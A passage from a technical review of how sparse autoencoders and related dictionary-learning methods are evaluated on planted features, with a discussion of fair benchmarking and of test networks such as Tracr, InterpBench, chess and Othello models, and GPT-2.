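A higher L0 means that more latents fire on each input, which generally requires lower thresholds. Lower thresholds mainly hurt the detection of rare features. For a common feature, with strength 5 and firing on 40% of inputs, a threshold of 3 gives 98% recall and over 99% precision. A probe can do better than such a latent on rare features because its weights can differ from the feature's own direction to cancel some of the interference.

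The best L0 for a narrow SAE may also be lower than the planted L0. If each latent tracked one feature, even a perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would have an L0 below 34, because the other 12,288 features would have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 seemed to suit most of their SAEs.

### How matching pursuit reconstructs with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to find out why matching pursuit recovered the planted features so poorly. They kept the number of features fixed, so the features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's explained variance rose, while its MCC and F1 fell.

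The explanation lies in how matching pursuit selects latents. The latent it picks at each step doesn't have to match a planted feature. It only has to overlap with what remains of the activation, and large overlaps are easier to find in fewer dimensions. We can estimate the effect for a dictionary of 4,096 random directions that has learned nothing:

| Dimensions | Similarity of the best-fitting latent | Squared error removed by the first step |
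|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 768 | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| 256 | 0.22 | 5.0% |

At an L0 of 25, matching pursuit selects 25 latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. Training can shape the latents to fit typical remainders better than random directions would. An ordinary encoder computes all its latent values from the original activation, so overlaps between latents only add errors that it can't correct later.

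Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits the noise from superposition, and suggest that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat. But their experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. The SAEs kept 4,096 latents throughout, so reducing the dimensions from 1,536 to 256 also increased the number of latents per dimension from 2.7 to 16. Some of the improvement in reconstruction may come from this higher ratio rather than from overlaps between planted features.

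### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with enough latents to give each planted feature its own, unlike the SAEs tested on SynthSAEBench. Even so, when all features fired equally often, only TopK SAEs recovered them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance.

Plascencia found an even larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The experiment came from an open problem in Lionel Levine's research agenda, which was to determine when SAEs recover planted features and when they merge them. Plascencia tested ten of the 165 combinations of nesting, L1 penalty and dictionary size that the problem specified, with 20 random starts each, for 200 runs. A run counted as full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge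 if it consisted almost entirely of two features, with a substantial contribution from each.

None of the 200 runs achieved full recovery, and none contained a merge. Only 215 (0.42%) of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent met the threshold. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with errors that imply an explained variance above 0.99 in every setting.

The latents were also far from sparse. The share of latents active on an average input was 10 to 28 times the share of planted features active. In the setting with the best median similarity among the 256-latent SAEs, about 115 latents were active on an average input, compared with 6 planted features. In every setting, an average of at least 75 latents were active in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct the activations while capturing very little about the planted directions.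 However, Plascencia counted any value above 10⁻⁸ as active, so many of these latents may have contributed almost nothing.

In Choi and colleagues' test, an L1 SAE almost perfectly recovered the directions of 3,072 equally common features in 768 dimensions. Yet its explained variance was close to that of the SAEs that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

| SAE | Explained variance | Recovery |
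|---|---|---|
| L1, 256 latents (Plascencia) | Above 0.99 | At most 0.5% of features at a similarity of 0.95 |
| BatchTopK, equal rates (Korznikov and colleagues) | About 0.67 | 0.1% of features at a similarity of 0.8 |
| L1, equal rates (Choi and colleagues) | 0.66 | MCC of 0.98 |

These results show that we can't infer recovery from explained variance alone. They come from different datasets, so we can't tell from them whether better reconstruction causes worse recovery.

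### Training length, the optimiser and the penalty

Plascencia tested whether the failure came from too little training or from the original protocol's use of the whole training set for every update. Both tests used the setting that gave the highest median similarity between a feature and its closest latent among the 256-latent SAEs. Doubling the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to small random batches, the usual practice, gave a similar median of 0.739, and the SAEs reached it about 64 times faster.

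This speed made it practical to test all 165 combinations with small batches. Another 3,300 runs produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of them used 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features. The best combination, with 512 latents and no nested features, matched an average of 4.6% of the features. The best with every pair nested matched 4.5%.

SAEs failed even on independent features, so hierarchies can't be the main cause of the failure. We can also infer little about absorption from the absence of merges, because most latents did not correspond to just one or two features. A latent that mixed five features, for example, would not count as a merge under Plascencia's definition.

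A more likely explanation is that the penalties were too weak. The loss was half the squared error plus the penalty times the sum of the latent values, and the penalties ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. If one feature fires alone and a latent matches it exactly, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is the feature's strength minus the penalty. Planted strengths were between 1 and 2, so even the strongest penalty would reduce the value by no more than 1%. Choi and colleagues chose a penalty that brought their L1 SAE's L0 to 67, close to the average of 60 planted features active at once. Both datasets had four planted features per dimension, though Plascencia's had more interference. Conjecture's SAEs failed in the same way in 2022 when the penalty was too low.

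There is some evidence against this explanation. The median similarity rose with the penalty up to 0.003 but fell from 0.727 to 0.584 at 0.01, and slightly more latents fired. Plascencia notes that this fits the known tendency of L1 penalties to shrink latent values, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Testing penalties of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 would help settle the question and would be quick, since 20 runs with small batches took less than ten minutes.

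Apart from the penalty, the main limits are that Plascencia tested only L1 SAEs and used only one planted dictionary. The results are good evidence that this training setup fails, but not that SAEs in general can't recover 256 features in 64 dimensions.

### Why rare features go missing

In the long-tailed version of Korznikov and colleagues' data, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

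All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance. This is less surprising because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Someone looking for a rare feature, such as one linked to an unusual kind of misbehaviour, would get little help from an SAE of this kind.

The benefit of more training is unclear because Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many activations they used in this test. The rarest features, which fire on about 3 inputs in a million, would appear about 30 times in 10 million activations, but about 600 times in 200 million.

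Choi and colleagues tested unequal rates more systematically. They planted 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 independent features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active. For each number of features, they used equal firing rates and three increasingly unequal distributions, which made 16 settings. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features and made five passes through a million activations. The table gives the MCC for the equal and the most unequal rates:

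| Planted features | TopK, equal rates | TopK, most unequal | L1, equal rates | L1, most unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Unequal rates made recovery worse for L1 SAEs at every size, and for TopK SAEs with up to 6,144 features. But with 9,216 or more features, TopK SAEs did better when the rates were unequal. This may be because equal rates made every feature fairly uncommon in the larger datasets, while unequal rates left some common enough to learn. These scores are averages over all features, so they are only indirect evidence about which ones the SAEs missed. The direct evidence that SAEs miss rare features first comes from Korznikov and colleagues.

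The most unequal setting is also rather artificial. Its formula gives the six most common features a firing rate of 1, so they are present in every activation.

### Solving for each activation separately

Choi and colleagues also tested a method without an encoder, called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). Training repeats three steps. First, with the current dictionary fixed, a solver finds the non-negative latent values for each activation that minimise

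½‖a − Df − b‖² + λ × (sum of the latent values)

The solver then keeps the latents it has selected but recalculates their values without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. Finally, training updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra term in this last step pushes apart latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

ConSDL recovered the planted features almost perfectly in settings where SAEs did badly. With 3,072 features, its MCC was 1.00 when all features were equally common and 0.94 when their rates were most unequal, a setting where the L1 SAE scored 0.33. With 6,144 equally common features, it scored 0.99. Choi and colleagues describe its recovery as near-perfect in all 16 settings. The compressed sensing rule of thumb suggests such recovery should be possible, since recovering 60 active features out of 12,288 takes about 640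 dimensions and the data have 768.

Another test shows why the solver has to be part of training. Choi and colleagues took the dictionaries that their SAEs had already learned and used a solver to recalculate the latent values. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 latents and equal rates, the average correlation between latent values and planted strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. For the one with 12,288 latents, it stayed at 0.02. A better solver can't improve the latent values much when most of the dictionary is wrong, but using one throughout training can produce a better dictionary.

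The solver alone may not be enough. Choi and colleagues note that Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained without an encoder but found that recovery got worse as the dictionary grew. ConSDL's other two steps may explain the difference, though the published tests of those steps used real activations rather than planted ones.

ConSDL also takes much more computation. On activations from Pythia-160M, training it with 12,288 latents took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE. The comparison on planted data gave each method the same number of passes through the data, so an SAE given the same amount of computation could have trained for longer. Plascencia's results suggest that longer training doesn't always help, but they come from a different design and much smaller data.

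The data also suit ConSDL, because the features are independent and each activation is an exact sparse sum of planted directions. ConSDL selects its active latents with an L1 penalty, which can favour the wrong dictionary when one feature fires only alongside another. Testing it on SynthSAEBench would show whether it keeps its advantage when features form hierarchies.

### Agreement between training runs

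Choi and colleagues used the same 16 settings to see whether SAEs that agree across training runs also recover more of the planted features. Agreement on directions had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of directions across methods and settings. This is encouraging because researchers can measure agreement, but not recovery, on real networks.

There were clear exceptions. With 3,072 features and the most unequal rates, matching pursuit SAEs from different runs learned similar wrong features, with an average matched similarity of 0.56 to one another but only 0.20 to the planted features.

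### Why the rankings disagree

The best design varied between datasets. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on SynthSAEBench but were among the designs that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. In Choi and colleagues' test with 3,072 equally common features, Matryoshka had an MCC of 0.82, while TopK and BatchTopK had 0.98. Only SynthSAEBench has hierarchies and gives the SAEs fewer latents than features. Both properties may favour a design that learns common, general features first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchies but didn't report results without them. Korznikov and colleagues also got a different ranking when they trained their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, so the data can't be the only reason the rankings differ.

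TopK's success is just as hard to generalise. It recovered nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, but did barely better than chance on Choi and colleagues' 12,288 in 768 dimensions. The second dataset should be easier by the compressed sensing rule, but it has almost four times as many directions to learn, and the amount of training may also differ. BatchTopK's near-total failure on the first dataset doesn't generalise either, since it matched TopK on the smallest of Choi and colleagues' datasets with equally common features.

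Matching pursuit failed in different ways on different data. On SynthSAEBench, it reconstructed the data well but recovered few of the planted features. On Choi and colleagues' data with 3,072 features, it had an MCC of 0.99 and an explained variance of 0.95 when the features were equally common, but an MCC of 0.20 and an explained variance of −0.31 when their rates were most unequal. Matching pursuit can therefore recover planted features when it has enough latents and the features are about equally common. Running it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents would show whether it fit the overlaps between features, instead of the features themselves, because its dictionary was narrow.

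## Comparing methods fairly

Anyone comparing methods has to choose the data, the scores, the competing methods and how much to tune each one. These choices can change the ranking even when nobody means to favour one method. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, and their advice helps work out why two teams ranked the same SAE designs differently on the same benchmark.

### What makes a comparison neutral

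A neutral comparison study compares existing methods, and its authors have no stake in any of them. Van Mechelen and colleagues, following earlier work by Boulesteix, add that the authors as a group should ideally know all the methods about equally well. An impartial team can still get poor results from a method it has rarely used, for example because it overlooks a bug.

An older definition of a neutral study was easier to check but weaker, because it had no criterion about who wrote the study. *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, a 2008 review, counted a study as neutral if its title contained a word such as "comparison" and named no specific method. The study also had to describe its methods precisely, use at least two datasets and apply a standard technique such as cross-validation.

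*An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (Hennig, 2021) is an example of a study designed to be neutral. Hennig had not helped to develop any of the nine methods, ran them mostly with default settings, and reported results for all 42 datasets. But Hennig concedes that complete neutrality is probably impossible, having long argued that the best method depends on the application. The data can also favour some methods. Eight of the 30 datasets with known groups were constructed to represent those groups equally, which helps methods that tend to produce clusters of equal size.

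### Why inventors' comparisons run optimistic

Most simulation studies of clustering probably appear in papers that introduce a new method. Hennig calls such studies method-centred and considers them legitimate, since inventors have to show that their method offers something new. However, it is a mistake to read these studies as neutral comparisons.

In 2013, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster surveyed articles in seven leading computational science journals and found that papers introducing a method very often reported that it performed best. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the white paper, adds that none of these papers appeared to be negative about its own method. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examines the same bias in bioinformatics.

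Selective reporting can make a method look better than its rivals even when it has no real advantage. Suppose a new method and its rival are equally good, so chance decides which scores higher on each dataset. An inventor who tries ten datasets has about a 95% chance of finding at least three on which the new method wins, and could report only those.

Choosing among versions of a method has a similar effect. Suppose an inventor tries ten versions, all exactly as good as the rival. If chance differences in score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring version will appear to lead by about 0.08 on average, but its expected lead on new data is zero.

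A method's inventors often fit it to simulated data before the formal comparison begins, even if they never hide a result. Hennig describes how they test early versions on simulated data, improve the method where it fails, and later publish results on similar data.

Testing the winning method again on data that played no part in choosing it can show whether the selection inflated its result. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* imitates a researcher who tries many methods on one part of a dataset and keeps the best result. It then applies the winning method to a separate part to see whether the result holds up. This retest is easy with planted features, because the experimenter can generate a new dictionary once the method is final.

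Unequal tuning is harder to spot in a published paper. The k-means algorithm, for instance, can get stuck in a poor solution, so careful users run it from many starting points and keep the best result. In 2003, Steinley compared three commercial k-means packages with a routine that does this. The packages mostly returned solutions that were not the best available or that recovered the true clusters less well. If a new method beats k-means run from a single starting point, the reason may be only that k-means needed more starts.

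### A procedure for a fair comparison

The white paper's first recommendation is to define what the study covers and include the strongest known competing methods, even those from other fields. Studies of SAEs should therefore include methods that solve for each activation separately, since these have done better than SAEs in several tests on planted data.

When methods differ in more than one part, Van Mechelen and colleagues advise testing every combination of the parts if possible. Schepers and colleagues did this in 2006 by combining seven ways of starting a clustering algorithm with seven ways of running it, which made 49 algorithms. Researchers could do the same with SAEs by testing each rule for choosing active latents, such as TopK or BatchTopK, with and without the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE. Most comparisons use a Matryoshka SAE only with BatchTopK, so they can't show how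 nested groups would work with TopK.

Each method should get the same prior information, a fair share of computing time, and similar effort from people with similar expertise. Hennig adds that nobody should tune a method to the particular simulated data, because users of real data have no true answer to tune against. This is a problem for SAE tests that set L0 to its true value in the simulated data. They treat the designs equally, but give every design information that nobody has about a real network.

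The data should include cases that might expose a method's weaknesses. Hennig finds failures especially informative on data where one would reasonably expect the method to work. For a Matryoshka SAE, such data could have common and rare features but no hierarchy. Researchers should also explain how they chose the data. According to *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, using several scores reduces over-optimism because a method rarely wins on all of them.

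Publishing the code, settings and random seeds lets other people check the comparison and add methods to it. The results should also include failed runs. Hennig warns that leaving them out favours unreliable methods, especially since the hardest datasets may cause the most failures.

Finally, researchers should report the conditions under which each method did best. Van Mechelen and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking changes between types of data or between scores before declaring one method best overall. They also want advice to depend on conditions that users can observe. Advice to use TopK when features are equally common is of little help to someone studying a language model, because nobody knows how common its features are. Dictionary size would be a more useful condition, since the user chooses it.

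### Two rankings on the same benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, not including TopK, and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered planted features best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained another 35 SAEs on the benchmark, using the same five designs at seven values of L0, so it didn't test TopK either.

Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on SynthSAEBench, including TopK, and got these results:

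| Design | MMCS, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

The earlier ranking left out TopK, so TopK's first place doesn't contradict it. The teams disagree about the three designs they both tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed Matryoshka above JumpReLU and BatchTopK, while Korznikov and colleagues placed it below both. Matryoshka trails BatchTopK by only 0.013 at an L0 of 20, which could be chance, but by 0.114 at an L0 of 100. The teams agree that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activations relatively poorly.

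The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Designs only they tested | L1, matching pursuit | TopK |
| Recovery scores | MCC and F1 | MMCS |
| Latents | 4,096 | Unclear |
| L0 | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Training activations | 200 million | Not stated |
| Random seeds per setting | 5 | Not stated |
| Extra loss term for unused latents in Matryoshka | Modified version | Not stated |

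MMCS can be misleading when an SAE has few latents. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters of their own planted-feature test, in which the SAEs had 3,200 latents. With 16,384 planted features, an SAE of that size would score only about 0.30 even if every latent matched a different feature perfectly, because the other features would have no close latent. If the SAEs were that small, Matryoshka's 0.309 could be an excellent result.

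However, the TopK scores are too high for this reading. With 3,200 latents, each latent would have to represent about five features. A latent midway between five perpendicular features has a similarity of 1/√5 = 0.45 with each of them. Even if all five overlapped with one another by 0.15, the typical overlap between nearest neighbours in this dataset, the similarity would rise only to 0.57. TopK scored 0.644 and 0.825, so either the SAEs had many more than 3,200 latents, or the average didn't cover all the planted features.

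### Which differences could explain the reversal

Wider SAEs seem the more likely explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs one latent per planted feature in their own test. If they did the same here, dictionary size could explain the reversal. Every design has to leave out or mix features with 4,096 latents, while the other designs could avoid mixing with 16,384, but a Matryoshka SAE's small first group of latents would still encourage it. This fits Choi and colleagues' results, where the Matryoshka SAE also did worse than BatchTopK when the dictionary had room for every feature.

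If the SAEs did have 3,200 latents, the dictionary sizes would be similar. If the average was also over latents, the choice of score would matter less, because such an average, like MCC for a small dictionary, measures how well each latent matches some feature. Differences in training would then be the most likely explanation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one part of the Matryoshka training. SAEs often have an extra loss term that trains unused latents to reduce the error left by the others. This term is usually applied to the error of the full dictionary, but they applied it separately to each nested group. This produced better Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0, where many latents otherwise went almost unused. They also adjusted some JumpReLU settings to suit the simulated data. They reported these changes, so others can test how much they matter.

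L0 alone can't explain the ranking at an L0 of 20, which is within the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. But the results at an L0 of 100 should be read with caution, because only 34 planted features are active on an average input. If every latent tracked a different feature, at least 66 of every 100 firings would be false alarms. MMCS doesn't measure when latents fire, so TopK could have poor precision despite its score of 0.825.

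The easiest test would be to calculate both sets of scores for the SAEs each team has already trained. If Matryoshka leads on MCC but trails on MMCS for the same SAEs, the choice of score explains at least part of the reversal.

The next step would be a crossed experiment with five designs: JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK without nested groups, and TopK and BatchTopK with them. Training each at two sizes (4,096 and 16,384 latents) and two values of L0 (20 and 100), with five seeds, would take 100 runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15 to 20 minutes per SAE with 4,096 latents on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At that speed, the 50 smaller SAEs would take about 13 to 17 hours, and the larger ones would take longer.

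If Matryoshka led on every score at 4,096 latents and on none at 16,384, dictionary size would be the explanation. If the ranking stayed the same at both sizes, the next step would be to vary the extra loss term and then the amount of training. The experiment would also show whether TopK keeps its lead at the benchmark's standard size of 4,096 latents.

### Matching pursuit on two kinds of hierarchy

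*From flat to hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced matching pursuit SAEs, which did well on the paper's own simulated hierarchical data. When other researchers tested them on SynthSAEBench, which also contains hierarchies, the SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly.

Overlap between features may explain the difference. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions and no other feature is active. Once matching pursuit subtracts the "dog" part of an activation, only the "golden retriever" part remains, and the next step can find it. This kind of hierarchy suits the method very well. But in SynthSAEBench, about 32 other features are also active, and their overlaps can cause errors at each step.

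The implementation could also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso always ran the full number of steps, without stopping early when little of the activation remained or when the method selected the same latent again. They say early stopping complicates training and that nobody has shown it improves results. Still, the method's inventors might have chosen different settings. Hennig suggests asking the inventors of competing methods how to tune their methods.

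Varying the hierarchy and the amount of overlap together could help distinguish these explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied them only one at a time. If matching pursuit recovered hierarchical features well at low overlap and poorly at high overlap, both sets of results could be correct for the data used.

### Who builds the benchmarks

Some of the people who build SAE benchmarks also develop SAE designs. The clearest case is SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on real language models, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, who both worked on SAEBench, also co-authored the Matryoshka design, which scored well on it. Nanda co-authored BatchTopK too, and he and Arthur Conmy, another SAEBench author, both co-authored JumpReLU. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and they are not evidence that anyone skewed a result.

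David Chanin is an author of both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. Neither he nor Adrià Garriga-Alonso helped write the papers that introduced the designs they compared, although they did develop the modified training for Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov and all five co-authors had earlier proposed a design called OrtSAE but did not include it in their comparison. The conflict over Matryoshka SAEs is therefore not a dispute between inventors of rival designs, and neutral authorship alone would not have prevented it.

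The tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and by Korznikov and colleagues come closer to a neutral comparison than the other large tests on planted features from 2026. Choi and colleagues compared SAEs with their own method, and Plascencia tested only L1 SAEs. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out TopK and adjusted some designs more than others, and Korznikov and colleagues' results on SynthSAEBench come from a brief supplement to a paper on another subject.

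*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) covers more designs, evaluating all seven in the SAEBench collection, including TopK and Matryoshka, at three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. These SAEs were trained on activations from real language models, whose true features are unknown, so the evaluation can't measure how many of those features the SAEs recovered.

Hennig suggests another way to deal with authors' interests, a joint study in which the inventors of each method contribute a dataset they expect to favour it. For SAEs, the inventors of matching pursuit could supply their hierarchical data and the inventors of Matryoshka SAEs could supply theirs. Running every design on every dataset would show which designs do well only on their inventors' data.

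## Testing on networks whose workings are partly known

Researchers have also tested methods on networks that fall between simulated activations and ordinary language models. They may know the program a network runs, the state of the game it is following, the facts in its prompt, or a behaviour trained into it. In roughly that order, the networks become more like ordinary language models, and researchers know less about what happens inside them.

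### Networks built from a program

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions roughly correspond to attention and MLP layers.

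One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each letter as "x" or not, then averages the marks. Tracr lays out the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It turns the marking step into an MLP block and the averaging step into an attention head (one unit of an attention layer), and assigns both to layers. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables, and writes out the weights. The network has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables.

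We know exactly what a compiled network computes and where, but its variables are unusually easy to find because they are not in superposition and most of the weights are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for an SAE-based method at finding the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that perform the computation, in four Tracr networks. An attention component counted as part of the circuit if it wrote anything substantial to the residual stream, so the method only had to distinguish these components from ones that wrote almost nothing. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

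Making a compiled network more realistic can change which features a method should find. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost always right, but it seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original program used a separate dimension for each position. An SAE that found the new representation would score badly against the original program.

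*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trained new networks to follow a program's circuit. It used interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but replace one component's activation with its value from another input. Suppose the letter-counting program reads "xxxx", but its marks are replaced with those for "aaaa". Its final answer changes from 1 to 0, and training rewards the new network for making the same change when the matching component's activation is swapped. Other components could still contribute to the output, so training also swaps their activations and penalises any effect this has.

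InterpBench has 86 of these networks, and their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do. But setting components outside the planted circuits to zero still affected the output, so the circuits may not be entirely accurate. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, were also very small, which may explain why some gradient-based methods for finding circuits did poorly. Both problems may come from the training. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs because each network performs only one small task and has too few features to show superposition. A follow-up, *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks*, trained networks in which several circuits share an MLP layer, and proposed testing SAEs on them later.

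Planting a circuit in this way often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. For 21 of them, the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left 8. A benchmark built this way may therefore overrepresent computations that are easy to train. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 of the existing networks to test AI agents that explain what each part of a circuit does. The best agents classified 79% of the parts correctly and identified 83% of the overall tasks.

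Another approach puts the program inside an existing language model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large to represent a compiled program's variables in part of its residual stream while preserving its general language ability. Accuracy on three tasks was between 95% and 99.9%. Adding noise to that part of the residual stream did more harm than adding it in random directions, which suggests that the model used the planted variables. On strings three times as long as those in training, accuracy was 98.5% for bracket matching but only 2.8% for counting. The planted program may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does on inputs unlike its training data.

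The newest approach is to write a network's weights directly in code, without training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this for transformers. The networks written with Claude Opus 5.5 had perfect test accuracy on all 13 algorithmic tasks. The agents also built a sentiment classifier from 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule for negation. Networks like this could be used to test feature-discovery methods against known answers on language tasks, but they may look nothing like trained networks. The network that finds greatest common divisors, for example, repeats a block of three units 1,000 times.

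### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, let training choose the features but made them easy to list. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the 8 most active can contribute at any position. Each contributing neuron adds its own fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the layer's 256-dimensional output, so the output is an exact sparse sum of known directions.

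An SAE trained on one layer's output with the right settings (8,192 latents and k = 8) had a normalised reconstruction error of only 0.038, but its MMCS with the neurons' directions was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709. Random directions would score about 0.24, so the scores corrected for chance are roughly 0.30 and 0.62. Recovering 8 active features out of 8,192 takes about 111 dimensions by the compressed sensing rule of thumb, and 256 were available, so superposition alone is unlikely to explain the SAE's low score. The transcoder also did better in tests with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

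However, the comparison favors transcoders. The transcoder picks its 8 strongest responses to the input and adds up their directions, just as the layer does, so it could in principle copy the layer exactly. It would not have this advantage on an ordinary MLP layer.

We know for certain which neurons fire and what they add to the output, but not whether each neuron stands for one concept. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 neurons and use the descriptions to predict when they would fire. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Most of the neurons therefore seem fairly easy to interpret, though forcing the model to use so few at once may have made its features tidier than an ordinary model's.

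### Board games and formal languages

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two transformers, one trained to predict the next move in chess and the other in Othello. The training data listed only the moves, but linear probes can read the board from the networks' activations. The rules determine the board after every move, so the right answer is known for 768 chess properties (12 types of piece on 64 squares), such as whether there is a white knight on f3, and for 128 Othello properties.

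The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents on 512-dimensional activations and used two scores. Coverage finds the latent with the highest F1 for each property and averages these F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. It then predicts the board in 1,000 other games from the latents that fire, and calculates the F1 of those predictions. The best results were:

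| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because several latents can each detect a property in only some of the positions where it occurs. Suppose three latents each detect the knight on f3 in a different third of those positions, with no false alarms. Each has a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, but together they detect the knight every time. The SAEs therefore captured most of the board without a separate latent for each piece on each square.

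The networks with random weights show how much of the score does not depend on learned structure. Correcting coverage for this baseline gives 0.42 for chess and 0.34 for Othello, which reverses their order. The probes show that the activations contain information the SAEs missed, but the probes had the advantage of training on labelled boards.

The network may not represent the board in the same terms as the known board state. Most interpretable latents tracked pieces relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves. If they had included Black's moves, a latent for "my knight is on f3" would have scored badly as a detector of white knights, even if it matched the network's own variable exactly. Another latent detected a rook threatening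 a queen anywhere on the board, which a list of pieces on squares doesn't include. The success of the probes doesn't show that the network uses the variables they predict, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a useful predictor need not be a variable the model uses.

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as strings of correctly balanced brackets, raise the same problem. We know the rules that define the strings, but we can only assume that the network follows them internally. A latent can have a high F1 for a grammatical property without playing any part in the network's predictions. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on such networks found meaningful features, but that changing those features did not have the intended effects. A modified SAE objective that used the structure of the data produced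 features with predictable effects.

### Known variables in a real model

GPT-2 Small, which nobody trained for interpretability research, can complete sentences such as "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a coat to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had traced the circuit for this task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by three attributes: the correct answer, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. They then calculated a direction for every value of each attribute, for example:

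d(answer is Ana) = average activation when the answer is Ana − average activation over all prompts

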